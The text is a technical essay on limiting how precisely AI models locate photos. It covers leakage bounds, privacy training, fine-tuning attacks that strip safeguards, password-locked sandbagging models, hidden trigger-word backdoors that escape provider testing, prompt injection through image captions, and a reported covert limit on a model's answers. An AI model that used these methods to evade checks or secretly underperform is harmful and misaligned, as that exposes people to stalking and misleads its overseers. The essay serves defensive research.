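The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown, and multiplying by the final probability gives little weight to growth that leaves the asker almost as ignorant as before. Suppose an asker starts with 10,000 equally likely streets, and the reply "Braga" cuts these to 1,500. The leakage about the true street is about 0.002 bits. If another asker has already narrowed the options to three streets, one each in Porto, Braga and Vigo, the same reply identifies the street and leaks 1.6 bits.

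Their condition for a safe system, which they call information censorship, has two parameters, k and ε. Take the average leakage over all the replies the system might give. For any k questions, and for any asker whose prior belongs to a stated collection, this average must be at most ε. (This ε is in bits, whereas the ε of geo-indistinguishability is per metre or per kilometre.)

Checking every combination of k questions soon becomes impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound on total leakage based on the leakage from single questions. If one exchange leaks at most ε on average, k exchanges chosen in advance leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. That term is zero if the replies are independent given the true answer. In that case, a developer who can tolerate one bit of leakage over sixteen questions would have to keep each reply to a sixteenth of a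 bit.

One simple defence gives the model's real reply with probability t and an empty one otherwise. To keep leakage within a limit of ε bits, t must be at most ε divided by the most that a single reply could leak. If a reply could leak 10 bits and the limit is 1 bit, the system may answer only 10% of the time, and its usefulness falls to 10% of what it was. If the limit is a sixteenth of a bit per question, it may answer only 0.6% of the time. Honest users lose as much as hostile ones wherever the defence applies.

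This defence is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every defence that meets the condition. What an honest user can learn from a reply is at most the sum of three parts:

- the leakage limit ε
- the part of the user's question that the protected fact wouldn't settle
- whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers.

The trade-off between usefulness and safety is mildest when legitimate users need only a coarse answer. For a journalist who needs only the country, the last two parts can be large, so a coarse answer can be both useful and safe. But a lost hiker needs the exact spot, which is the same fact a stalker wants, and no defence can use their prompts alone to give it to the hiker and withhold it from the stalker.

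Geo-indistinguishability limits something different, and neither guarantee implies the other.

| | Geo-indistinguishability | Information censorship |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Shift in the odds between any two places, by distance | Expected gain in belief in forbidden answers |
| Replies covered | Every possible reply | The average over replies |
| Priors covered | All | Only those in a stated collection |
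| After n independent replies | nε | nε |

Information censorship limits the average leak, so a limit of 0.25 bits would allow the model described earlier, which names the street in one transcript out of 50 but leaks only about 0.2 bits on average. Geo-indistinguishability limits every reply and forbids this model, because the model can name a street when that is the true location but never when the true location is the next street. However, geo-indistinguishability allows a reply to greatly shift the odds between distant places. Information censorship doesn't depend on distance and can protect any fact with a definite answer, including an age or a diagnosis.

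The result also depends on which priors the developer includes in the collection. If the developer leaves out the asker with the three-street shortlist, the bound may look reassuring, but it doesn't apply to that asker. With that asker included, even "Braga" may be too much to say. Geo-indistinguishability doesn't require the developer to choose a set of priors.

Training alone doesn't establish either bound. To prove either, the developer would need to know how likely each reply is for every possible prompt and true location.

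### Training models to judge the context

Training can still make models better at deciding what to share. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) had models reason explicitly about which information suits a task, then used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. The reward was the share of necessary facts that the reply included minus the share of inappropriate facts that it included. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens, a separate test of AI agents.

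*It Takes Two* compares this method with a newer one, in which a model writes reasons for and against sharing each fact. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one guided by the reasons for sharing and the other by those for withholding, and training pulls the model towards replies that both would give. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Measure | Before training | Lan and colleagues' method | Two teachers |
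|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld inappropriate facts | 35.3% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| Included necessary facts | 68.2% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Did both | 23.3% | 43.3% | 53.4% |
| Leaked on PrivacyLens | 46.9% | 40.0% | 36.3% |

The gains are large in the first three rows, which come from tasks like those in the training data. Both methods helped much less on PrivacyLens, where the tasks are different. With another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, leakage on PrivacyLens rose slightly after either kind of training. A hostile prompt is likely to differ from the training data even more than PrivacyLens does. *It Takes Two* does not test adversarial instructions, leaving them to future work, so its results are evidence only of better judgement with cooperative users.

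The reward also affects what a model learns. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Lan and colleagues' reward for checking only whether listed strings appear in the reply. Such a reward would treat "the street behind the cathedral" as safe if only the street's name was on the list. Tamber and colleagues instead collected 3,516 judgements, with written reasons, from 599 people on pairs of agents' replies, and showed them to the scoring model. Small agents trained this way followed human privacy norms better. Such a scorer could penalize a coarse answer that still gives the place away, provided people had marked similar answers as leaks.

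### How far results on refusals carry over

Most research on hostile prompts measures whether a model refuses. Prompts that overcome a refusal would probably also overcome a coarse answer, since they can exploit the same willingness to help and the model still knows the street. Resistance is less likely to carry over. A model that has refused can repeat its refusal, but one that has answered "Portugal" has already agreed to discuss the location, and the user can ask for just a little more detail each time. This may be why o3 withstood the malicious prompt but gave in to the narrowing questions.

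*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that models correctly refused direct requests for protected information but still revealed it through their other replies. It concludes that a real defence would need replies whose probabilities hardly depend on the protected value. *It Takes Two* has almost the same ideal, that the model should answer as if it had never seen the inappropriate facts. For the Braga photo, this means that every reply should be one that a model knowing only "northern Portugal" could have given. In *It Takes Two*, training directly towards that ideal made the model withhold more but also leave out much more of what the task needed.

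The models that resisted best in the location tests did so largely by refusing. With the malicious prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 over-disclosed on only 9.6% of photos but under-disclosed on 42.2%, and o3 under-disclosed on 45.6%. In Chen and colleagues' test, the best combination of model and method matched the annotators' level of disclosure on 48.1% of photos under the malicious prompt, compared with about 40% for refusing every time.

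## Whether coarsening holds under fine-tuning

A hostile prompt affects one conversation, and the next user gets the model as its developer trained it. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so if it removes the coarse answers, they are gone for everyone who uses that version. This can happen in three ways:

- Someone downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to name the street.
- A customer sends training examples to a company such as OpenAI, which fine-tunes a closed model on them and hosts the result.
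- A developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose, such as customer support, and the coarse answers wear away by accident.

No one appears to have published a direct test, which would train a model to give coarse locations and then retrain it to give exact ones. The available evidence concerns related behaviours (refusing harmful requests, hiding an ability on purpose and keeping personal facts private), so any conclusion about locations is an inference.

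### Why brief retraining could be enough

A simplified calculation shows why coarse answers may be easy to undo. Suppose a model gives each possible answer a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose also that fine-tuning on coarse answers subtracts the same amount, c, from every street's score. If c is 7, the odds of naming a street rather than the city fall by a factor of about 1,100, but the right street still ranks above the wrong ones. Someone who wants the street names back only has to bring c back to zero, and every photo they train on moves c in that direction. If fine-tuning had erased the model's knowledge, they would have to teach it each street again.

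Real training is messier, but several experiments fit this picture. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were almost identical in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened when the hidden skills were multiplication and division.

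This is a problem for the ideal, discussed earlier with hostile prompts, that every reply should be one that a model knowing only "northern Portugal" could have given. A model could meet that ideal perfectly and still quickly recover street-level detail when someone retrains it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, measured how much retraining such a recovery takes. They trained models to answer as badly as a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers to try to recover the full ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn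 from. Place names are also short, so recovering the ability to name locations may take closer to a few hundred photos than one.

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. If coarse location answers work the same way, retraining a model on photos of Portugal might also restore its street-level answers for Japan.

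Fine-tuning doesn't always work this well. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared ways of recovering abilities from Mistral models that researchers had made to underperform. Some were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had scrambled their internal processing of the task. The table shows the accuracy that three methods recovered on the base version of the model.

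| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| The paper's own method, which also changes the model's weights | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Fine-tuning recovered little from the password-locked model, and its results varied widely between runs. Five examples in the prompt, with no retraining, recovered more than either kind of weight change. A developer who found that a coarsened model resisted fine-tuning would therefore have shown only that one method failed, and someone with the weights could try others.

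### Retraining an open-weight model

In 2023, several groups, including Qi and colleagues, found that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. A few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals, and even harmless data could weaken them.

Developers have since proposed dozens of defences, but the basic result still holds. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved fine-tuning. They scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means a specific and convincing answer. They counted only attacks that left a model with at least nine-tenths of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that has lost much of its knowledge is less useful to an attacker. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. Larger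 models were no safer. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

Some of the 21 models had undergone tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a safeguard survive later fine-tuning, for example by simulating an attack during training. One method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven such defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. According to a review they cite, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers usually break the defences within several hundred.

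These tests concern refusals, but coarse answers are probably no harder to undo, because they too are a learned preference about what to say. The training material for undoing them is also easier to get, since anyone with a phone can take photos and record the location of each.

*GeoLocSFT* (Yi and Shan, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on about 2,700 photos with known coordinates. On a worldwide benchmark, the share of photos the model placed within 750 km of their true location rose from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the share within 1 km rose only from 1.7% to 2.4%. Gemma had not been trained to give coarse answers, so the experiment did not test whether fine-tuning can undo such training. But it suggests that someone who retrains a coarsened model can expect to recover roughly the street-level accuracy it had before, and not much more.

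To test directly whether coarsening holds, researchers could retrain a coarsened model and the original model on 10, 100 and 1,000 photos and measure how often each names the right street. If the coarsened model caught up after 10 photos, the earlier training had only hidden its knowledge of the streets. Counting how often it names any street would not be enough, because a retrained model might invent street names.

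### Fine-tuning through a provider

A provider that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers keeps the weights and can inspect the training examples, add its own, test the finished model and monitor its output. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that researchers defeated all four safeguards at once in an experiment on GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. The survey also describes attacks that use only harmless-looking data.

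Coarsening is especially vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless-looking data. An estate agent who wants a model that writes listings might submit a few thousand photos of houses with their addresses. Nothing in those examples is offensive or illegal, so a filter for harmful content would not reject them. Yet they teach the model to name the street when shown an ordinary house, which coarse-answer training was meant to prevent. To catch these examples, the provider would need a rule specifically about locations, and would then have to decide whether to turn the estate agent away.

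Testing the finished model could reveal the problem, unless the customer deliberately hides it. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned models to handle personal information freely when a trigger word appeared in the prompt and cautiously when it didn't. The models leaked more when the word was present and behaved normally without it. A provider that tested such a model on a thousand residential photos, without knowing the trigger, might find nothing wrong.

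Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider can limit how much training a customer does. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Booster, a defence they tuned against this attack, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Some defences that fail against someone who has the weights may therefore be worthwhile when the provider limits training.

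### Wearing the behaviour away by accident

Goel and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning by developers who mean no harm. They fine-tuned five OpenAI models and one open-weight model on 3,000 invented exchanges with an office assistant. In one version of the data, the assistant asked before looking through a user's emails or files, while in the other it decided for itself what to look at, which was appropriate for its role. The assistant solved the tasks equally well in both versions.

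The models trained on the cautious version kept nearly all of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, the test of AI agents. Those trained on the independent version lost 70.2% of theirs on average, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98.1%. The losses on CIMemories, the memory test, were smaller, at about 15%. Although no training example showed a privacy violation, the models had apparently learned that they could use any information they had access to.

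Fine-tuning on existing datasets had a milder effect. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy on PrivacyLens after fine-tuning. The models in the first three rows were fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, and the model in the last row on programming data.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
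| The same emotional conversations, with users' demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Code that prints a program's internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems caused a loss of only about 1.7%, so fine-tuning itself isn't the cause. The code result is the most surprising because the examples contain no personal data. Goel and colleagues suspect that a model that learns to print everything in a program also becomes more likely to reveal any other information it has.

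A developer might not notice any of this, because after training on the emotional or customer-support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and their common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved. In the open-weight model, the internal representations of common sense changed little, while those related to privacy changed sharply in the last layers. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most damaging reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss on the emotional conversations from 24.3% to 14.9%.

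If a rule about locations is as fragile as these privacy norms, a travel company could erode it by training a model to write detailed, helpful itineraries. The company would have no reason to test the model on photos of private homes. A developer's own later training could also erode the rule, so it makes sense to measure over-disclosure again after each later training stage.

### Making the model forget

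If fine-tuning can restore a hidden ability, a developer might instead try to remove it through machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. In the closest experiment to photo geolocation, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three celebrities while still recognizing those of seven others (*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*).

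Many methods only stopped the model from saying the name. After one called SLUG, the model failed to name the people it was meant to forget in about 96% of photos, but when asked whether a photo showed a particular one of them, it still answered correctly about 89% of the time. The most successful method changed only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, and passed both tests without harming the model's other abilities.

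Lin and colleagues then retrained the models on photos of the forgotten people. With SLUG, retraining on 1% of those photos, roughly a dozen, undid more than 80% of the forgetting. With MMUnlearner, the most robust method, the forgetting held until the retraining used half of the photos (still only a few hundred), or three-quarters when the test questions were worded differently.

It is less clear whether unrelated training also restores knowledge. In Lin and colleagues' tests, training on up to 1,000 images of other subjects restored none. But the models also became worse at recognizing the seven people they were supposed to remember, so they may have been losing their ability to recognize faces. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites earlier work in which training language models on unrelated tasks did recover forgotten information.

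Lee and colleagues propose distillation as a remedy. A developer first makes a model unlearn something, then trains a new model with random starting parameters to imitate it. The new model learns the old one's behavior but not the knowledge left in the old one's parameters. In their tests, such models relearned the forgotten skill far more slowly than the ones they imitated, and in some cases about as slowly as models that had never had it. A variant that damages the old model's parameters and then repairs them matched the most robust results with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

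The main experiments used very small models and skills that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English. With locations, the old model might still give the true street a slightly higher probability than its neighbours, and a new model trained to match those probabilities could then learn the detail the developer wants to remove. This is a guess, but a developer could check it by comparing how the two models rank candidate streets.

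### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also remove the relevant material before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and their other abilities did not measurably suffer.

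The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the material removed from their training data, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further and actively suppressed medical knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model while it learned everything else. Restoring the model's grasp of medical papers took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

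O'Brien and colleagues interpret their result cautiously, because their longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run a hundred training steps can usually run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be the training material, since the biology documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. For locations, this obstacle hardly exists, because Flickr has millions of photos with coordinates, and Yi and Shan started from a collection of about 600,000 street-level images.

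Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing facts. The filtered models did well on questions about the dangerous topics when they were given a passage that contained the answer. A photo can supply missing facts in the same way, because it may show a street sign, a bus route or the name of a shop. A model that has never read about a street can still read the sign and find the street on a map.

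### Whether filtering could remove location inference

Knowledge of dangerous biology comes from a small, recognizable share of documents, but the ability to locate photos draws on far more of the training data. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on Street View images from around the world. Many had a median error below 300 km, although nobody had trained them specifically for the task. To remove this ability, a developer would have to filter out what roofs, road markings, trees and alphabets look like in different countries, which would make the model worse at answering almost any question about a picture.

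Even photos without buildings or signs contain enough information for a rough guess at their location. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used models' internal representations to predict where photos were taken, after removing images whose captions mentioned countries or coordinates. For the best model, the predictions explained 63% of the variation in location for lakes and 66% for piers. This is far from street-level precision, but it suggests that a good general description of a landscape already contains a lot of information about its location.

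Filtering might work better for the last step, from city to street, because recognizing a particular corner often depends on a specific fact, much as the biology questions did. One of Anthropic's examples is a photo of the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town. Claude Mythos 5 placed it correctly, but a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Melbourne and Wellington. A model that had never read about the Cape Town pub might have identified only the country, and coarsening is meant to imitate that kind of ignorance.

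Finding and removing such facts would be difficult, because they are scattered through restaurant reviews, novels, news reports and photo captions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents removes too much. It filters individual tokens instead, which would let a developer delete an address and keep the review around it. Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes one that caught 98% of its target, but only 44% of what it flagged was material it was meant to catch.

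A filtered model would also give every user less information about streets. It couldn't identify the pub in a tourist's photo, and the developer couldn't restore that ability for trusted users by changing its policy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database of the missing facts. For locations, an ordinary map would serve the same purpose, but the developer would have to control who could use it with the model.

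### When an open-weight model already names the place

Nobody needs to fine-tune a model to get precise answers if it already gives them. In Anthropic's photo test, Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photos within a kilometre of their true location. Claude Mythos Preview, the best closed model, placed 23.7%, so Kimi K3 was that precise about 70% as often.

This limits what a closed model can protect by answering coarsely. If Mythos Preview named only the city, it would protect a photo from a Kimi K3 user only if Mythos Preview can place that photo within a kilometre and Kimi K3 can't. At least 7% of the test photos fit this description, which is the difference between the two models' rates. The share could be as high as 23.7% if the models succeed on entirely different photos, but this is unlikely because the same landmarks should be easy for both. For Claude Opus 5, which placed 18.0% within a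 kilometre, the minimum is only 1.3%.

These figures assume that the asker knows about Kimi K3 and can run it. A popular chatbot's coarse answers keep their full benefit when the asker uses no other model. Even a Kimi K3 user can't tell which sixth of its answers are right, although a city-level reply from a better model would help rule out many of the wrong ones.

The protection may also be temporary. Hossain and colleagues put the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. A photo may stay online for years. If that gap persists, a closed model that withholds the street where the photo was taken protects the location for only several months, until someone can download a model that recognizes the street.

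## Enforcing the coarsening outside the model

A company that hosts its own model controls everything that passes between the model and the user. It can coarsen the answers with an ordinary program placed between the two, instead of training the model to do it. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning the model can change the program's rule.

### A locator, a map and a writer

In one such design, the precise estimate never reaches the asker:

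1. A model called the locator receives the photo and one fixed question. It doesn't see the user's message, and it returns only a pair of coordinates.
2. A program finds the cell of a fixed map that contains the coordinates, then deletes them.
3. The program stores the cell with a fingerprint of the image, a short code computed from the picture. If the image comes back, the program skips the first two steps and uses the stored cell.
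4. A second language model, the writer, receives the user's question and the name of the cell, but not the photo, and writes the reply.

For the Braga photo, the writer would receive only a phrase such as "Braga and nearby villages". A model trained to give coarse answers can still identify the street, but the writer doesn't have that information. A malicious prompt may get the writer to ignore its instructions, but not to reveal a street it never received. Asking sixteen yes-or-no questions wouldn't narrow the location further either, because the writer has to answer all of them from the same cell.

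The map needs larger cells where fewer people live. A developer can draw it in advance by adapting Gruteser and Grunwald's method of dividing squares into quarters, counting residents instead of vehicles. Their rule could reveal that someone was in the only quarter with too few people to report separately. To prevent this, the program should split a square only if all four quarters hold enough people.

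Suppose the minimum is 20,000 residents. A square 32 km across has quarters with 90,000, 45,000, 25,000 and 20,000 residents, so the program splits it. The quarter with 90,000 stays whole because splitting it would give parts with 60,000, 20,000, 8,000 and 2,000 residents, and the last two are below the minimum. As a result, 60,000 people in a fairly dense town share a cell 16 km across with the sparsely populated hills beside it.

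### Where the design breaks

The asker chooses the image, so they could add a caption to the Braga photo instructing the locator to return coordinates in Lisbon if the street is north of the cathedral. If the locator follows the instruction, the reply "Lisbon" reveals that the street is north of the cathedral, and a series of captions could narrow down the location as yes-or-no questions would. A locator that only turns pictures into coordinates, like the system that Haas and colleagues built, is safer than a general vision-language model because it isn't trained to follow instructions.

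Near-duplicate images can reveal more than the cell when the location is close to a border. The map is fixed, but the locator's estimate may change slightly with each crop. Suppose the estimates for different crops scatter around a point 1 km inside the Braga cell, with a standard deviation of 2 km in the direction of the border. About 31% of them will then land in the neighbouring cell. An asker who submits 100 crops and counts the replies can work out the distance to the border, typically to within about 260 m if the errors are independent. This narrows the location only to a strip along the border, but near a corner two strips may cross. In a square cell 16 km across, 23% of the area lies within 1 km of an edge.

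Storing the result prevents this only if the program recognizes the crops. A strict fingerprint changes when a single pixel does, so the program needs a more tolerant one that still matches after resizing and light cropping. If the fingerprint is too tolerant, it will match photos of similar streets in different towns, and the program will give one of them the other's cell.

Free text is a bigger problem. People also ask chatbots to translate a menu or identify a tree in a photo, and the writer can't help with these requests because it doesn't receive the picture. A general chatbot therefore needs another model that does receive it, and that model may be able to infer the street. The service then has to separate location questions from all others. "What does the sign on the corner say?" is a request to read text, but the answer may be a street name. The design gives full protection only in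 a service that does nothing except locate photos.

An asker gains less from using many accounts here than against a trained model, where every extra reply is another chance of a slip. All accounts get the same cell for a given photo, as long as they share one store. With separate stores, fifty accounts would get fifty separate estimates for the same photo.

The design does not protect against someone who runs an open-weight model, because they can leave out the program. It also requires the company to keep a precise locator running, which an employee or intruder might query directly.

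### Approximate location on phones and the web

Android and iOS already let users give an app an approximate location, and the operating system coarsens the position before passing it to the app. Android's code for this, the location fudger, adds a slowly changing random offset and then rounds the result to a grid. The offset makes it harder for an app to learn exactly where the phone was when the reported grid cell changed. On iPhones, the app receives an area several kilometres across.

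Browser developers have considered offering websites the same choice. W3C's *Approximate geolocation* (2025), the minutes of a discussion at the web standards organization, records a disagreement over how to report a coarse position. Matthew Reynolds, who chaired the discussion, wanted to keep reporting latitude and longitude so that existing websites would still work. Nick Doty objected that developers often mistake a coarse position in this format for an exact one, and mentioned the many news stories about people who turn up at an address that is only the centre of a rectangle. A city or state name is harder to misread, so the writer has good reason to name an area instead of giving its midpoint.

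Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went further. He said every method he knew of for blurring a position failed to protect privacy, especially over time, and thought presenting one as a privacy feature would be a mistake. Doty was less pessimistic about single requests, but agreed that protecting someone over time takes very sophisticated blurring. Another participant mentioned always returning the same point for an area, but Doty replied that this still endangers someone who regularly has coffee near the border between two areas.

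A photo service has the same problem at the borders between the areas it reports, and it can't easily copy Android's solution, which gives each phone its own offset that apps on other phones can't measure. Users of a photo service can submit pictures of known places and find where the reply changes, so an offset shared by all photos would soon be public.

Thomson suggested reversing the exchange, so that a shop's website publishes the locations of its branches and the browser picks the nearest without revealing where the user is. Similarly, a journalist who only needs to check an uploader's claim about where a photo was taken could name a country and ask a photo service whether the photo fits. The service would have to reject places smaller than a cell, since otherwise the asker could find the street by trying each one on a list.

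*Access Is Not Egress* (Das, August 2026) proposes a checkpoint on the device for data leaving an app that already has a precise position. The checkpoint would compare outgoing data with the precision allowed for that purpose and block anything finer. In the draft's example, a service that finds nearby pharmacies receives "Balasore, Odisha" instead of coordinates. The limit has to cover every route by which data can leave the device, including advertising code, the clipboard and an AI agent's tool calls. The draft is one independent inventor's proposal, not a standard, but the point about tool calls applies to the locator. If the locator could search the web, its searches might name the street, so the company would have to block or coarsen them and accept less accurate estimates.

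### Keeping count of earlier answers

A checkpoint outside the model can also keep a record of earlier releases, so that individually harmless answers don't add up to a history of someone's movements. In differential privacy, this accounting is called a privacy budget. Each noisy answer adds to the total ε, and once the total reaches a limit, the program refuses to answer or repeats an old answer.

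If a service allows each account two noisy answers about a photo, a person with fifty accounts can still get a hundred, enough to average away most of the noise.

A budget for each subject, meaning the person whose location could be revealed, would count all hundred answers together. It would also cover several photos of one person's neighbourhood. But to apply it, the provider must know that the photos concern the same person, and they may contain no name or face. Finding out would require matching people across accounts and keeping the results, which is the kind of surveillance the safeguard is meant to make harder. This is rarely a problem on a phone, because nearly every position it reports is its owner's. Even there, Das treats the record as sensitive and wants the device to store it locally and only for a limited time.

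A shared budget has side effects too. A stalker could use it up before a rescuer asks about the same place. A refusal would also reveal that someone else had been asking.

Providers may not know who is asking either. When a company builds an app on OpenAI's models, all its users' requests arrive through the company's account. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI asks these companies to send a separate identifier for each user. If they don't, one user's suspicious requests can lead to the whole organization losing access. This gives honest companies a reason to cooperate, but a stalker who writes their own app can make up as many identifiers as they like.

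The grid design needs less accounting because repeating the same cell reveals nothing new. The remaining risk comes from answers that name different cells, which across twenty dated photos could reveal when someone travelled between cities.

### Classifiers and their scope

Another option is to let the model answer and have a classifier, a smaller AI system, check the request or the reply. The GPTGeoChat moderators did this for locations. A classifier can be added to a general chatbot, whereas the grid design would remove most of the chatbot's uses. But the classifier has to recognize every possible way of referring to a street, including "the one behind the cathedral". The grid design avoids this problem because its writer doesn't have the street.

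Anthropic's September 2026 post about its photo tests also mentions new classifiers, but it doesn't clearly establish that they stop people from locating photos. The post's summary links the classifiers to misuse for both surveillance and weapons development, while its conclusion describes them as detecting and blocking requests related to weapons development. The narrower description is safer to rely on. Surveillance is one of seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), but disrupting a surveillance operation is different from checking every question about a photo.

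The company does check every request to its most capable public models, the Claude Fable series. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover offensive cybersecurity, a large share of biology questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and a narrow set of AI development tasks. The list does not include working out where a photo was taken. The checks also block attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which should make it harder for users to find a street name in it.

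### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Fable's checks flag a request in one of the listed areas, an older or weaker Claude model usually answers instead. This can work for biology, where the weaker model knows less that would help an attacker, but it would work poorly for locations. Judging by Anthropic's photo test, switching from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 5 would keep about three-quarters of the street-level answers, and even switching to Claude Sonnet 5 would keep about two-fifths.

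The weaker model would also give more wrong answers rather than vaguer ones. Opus 5 placed the Cape Town pub in Melbourne. "South Africa" would have been more useful to a journalist, and the stronger model could have given that answer.

A service that weakens its answers has to decide whether to tell users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately limited answers to some requests about AI development without informing users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics found this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI safety experts who usually side with the company joined the critics, and within about a day Anthropic apologized and decided to make the limits visible. Users now see a notice when the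 model changes and a label showing which model answered.

Few people were likely to receive a weakened answer, but nobody could rule out that theirs was one. If a model secretly gave coarse locations, people would have the same doubt about every location it gave. The secrecy would also conflict with the honesty norms that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

OpenAI's practice in 2026 is harder to establish. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber to OpenAI's coding tool Codex reported that it suddenly slowed on 12 February. The subscriber had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, but the log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that answered. They had received no notice of the switch, and it happened again after they verified their identity for cybersecurity work. The post is good evidence that one user's requests went to another model without notice, but it doesn't show why or how many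 others were affected.

OpenAI now tells developers who use its models through the API that suspicious cybersecurity activity can lead to an error labelled "cyber_policy" and a temporary loss of access. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. These rules don't cover Codex, which has separate safeguards.

Checks can mistakenly affect work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the model's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In a forum post titled *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a customer says they received such a warning after ordinary work on web pages, though only the customer's account is public.

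A classifier for locations would also make mistakes, but they could do less harm. If the service responds to a flag by naming only the city, a wrongly flagged tourist still gets the city but not the street. An error message would give the tourist neither, so with coarsening the developer can use a classifier that flags more readily.

### Access tiers for journalists and rescuers

Some people need the same precise answer that a stalker wants. Glukhov and colleagues showed that no defence can distinguish these people from stalkers by their prompts alone, so a provider needs other information about the asker, such as the result of an identity check.

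OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a system in February for security work, where a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a defender or an attacker. Users can verify their identity to do work that the safeguards might otherwise block. OpenAI later said that approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers, while requests that could cause real harm remain restricted. Approval for the standard tier, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service and the project, model and product named in the approval. A second tier, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on what Astra will do for accounts it considers higher risk.

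A location service could copy this by giving each tier its own map. The public would get cells with at least 20,000 residents, a verified newsroom might get districts, and a mountain rescue service could get the coordinates, with every request logged. A lost hiker wouldn't need an account, because the rescue service could ask on their behalf.

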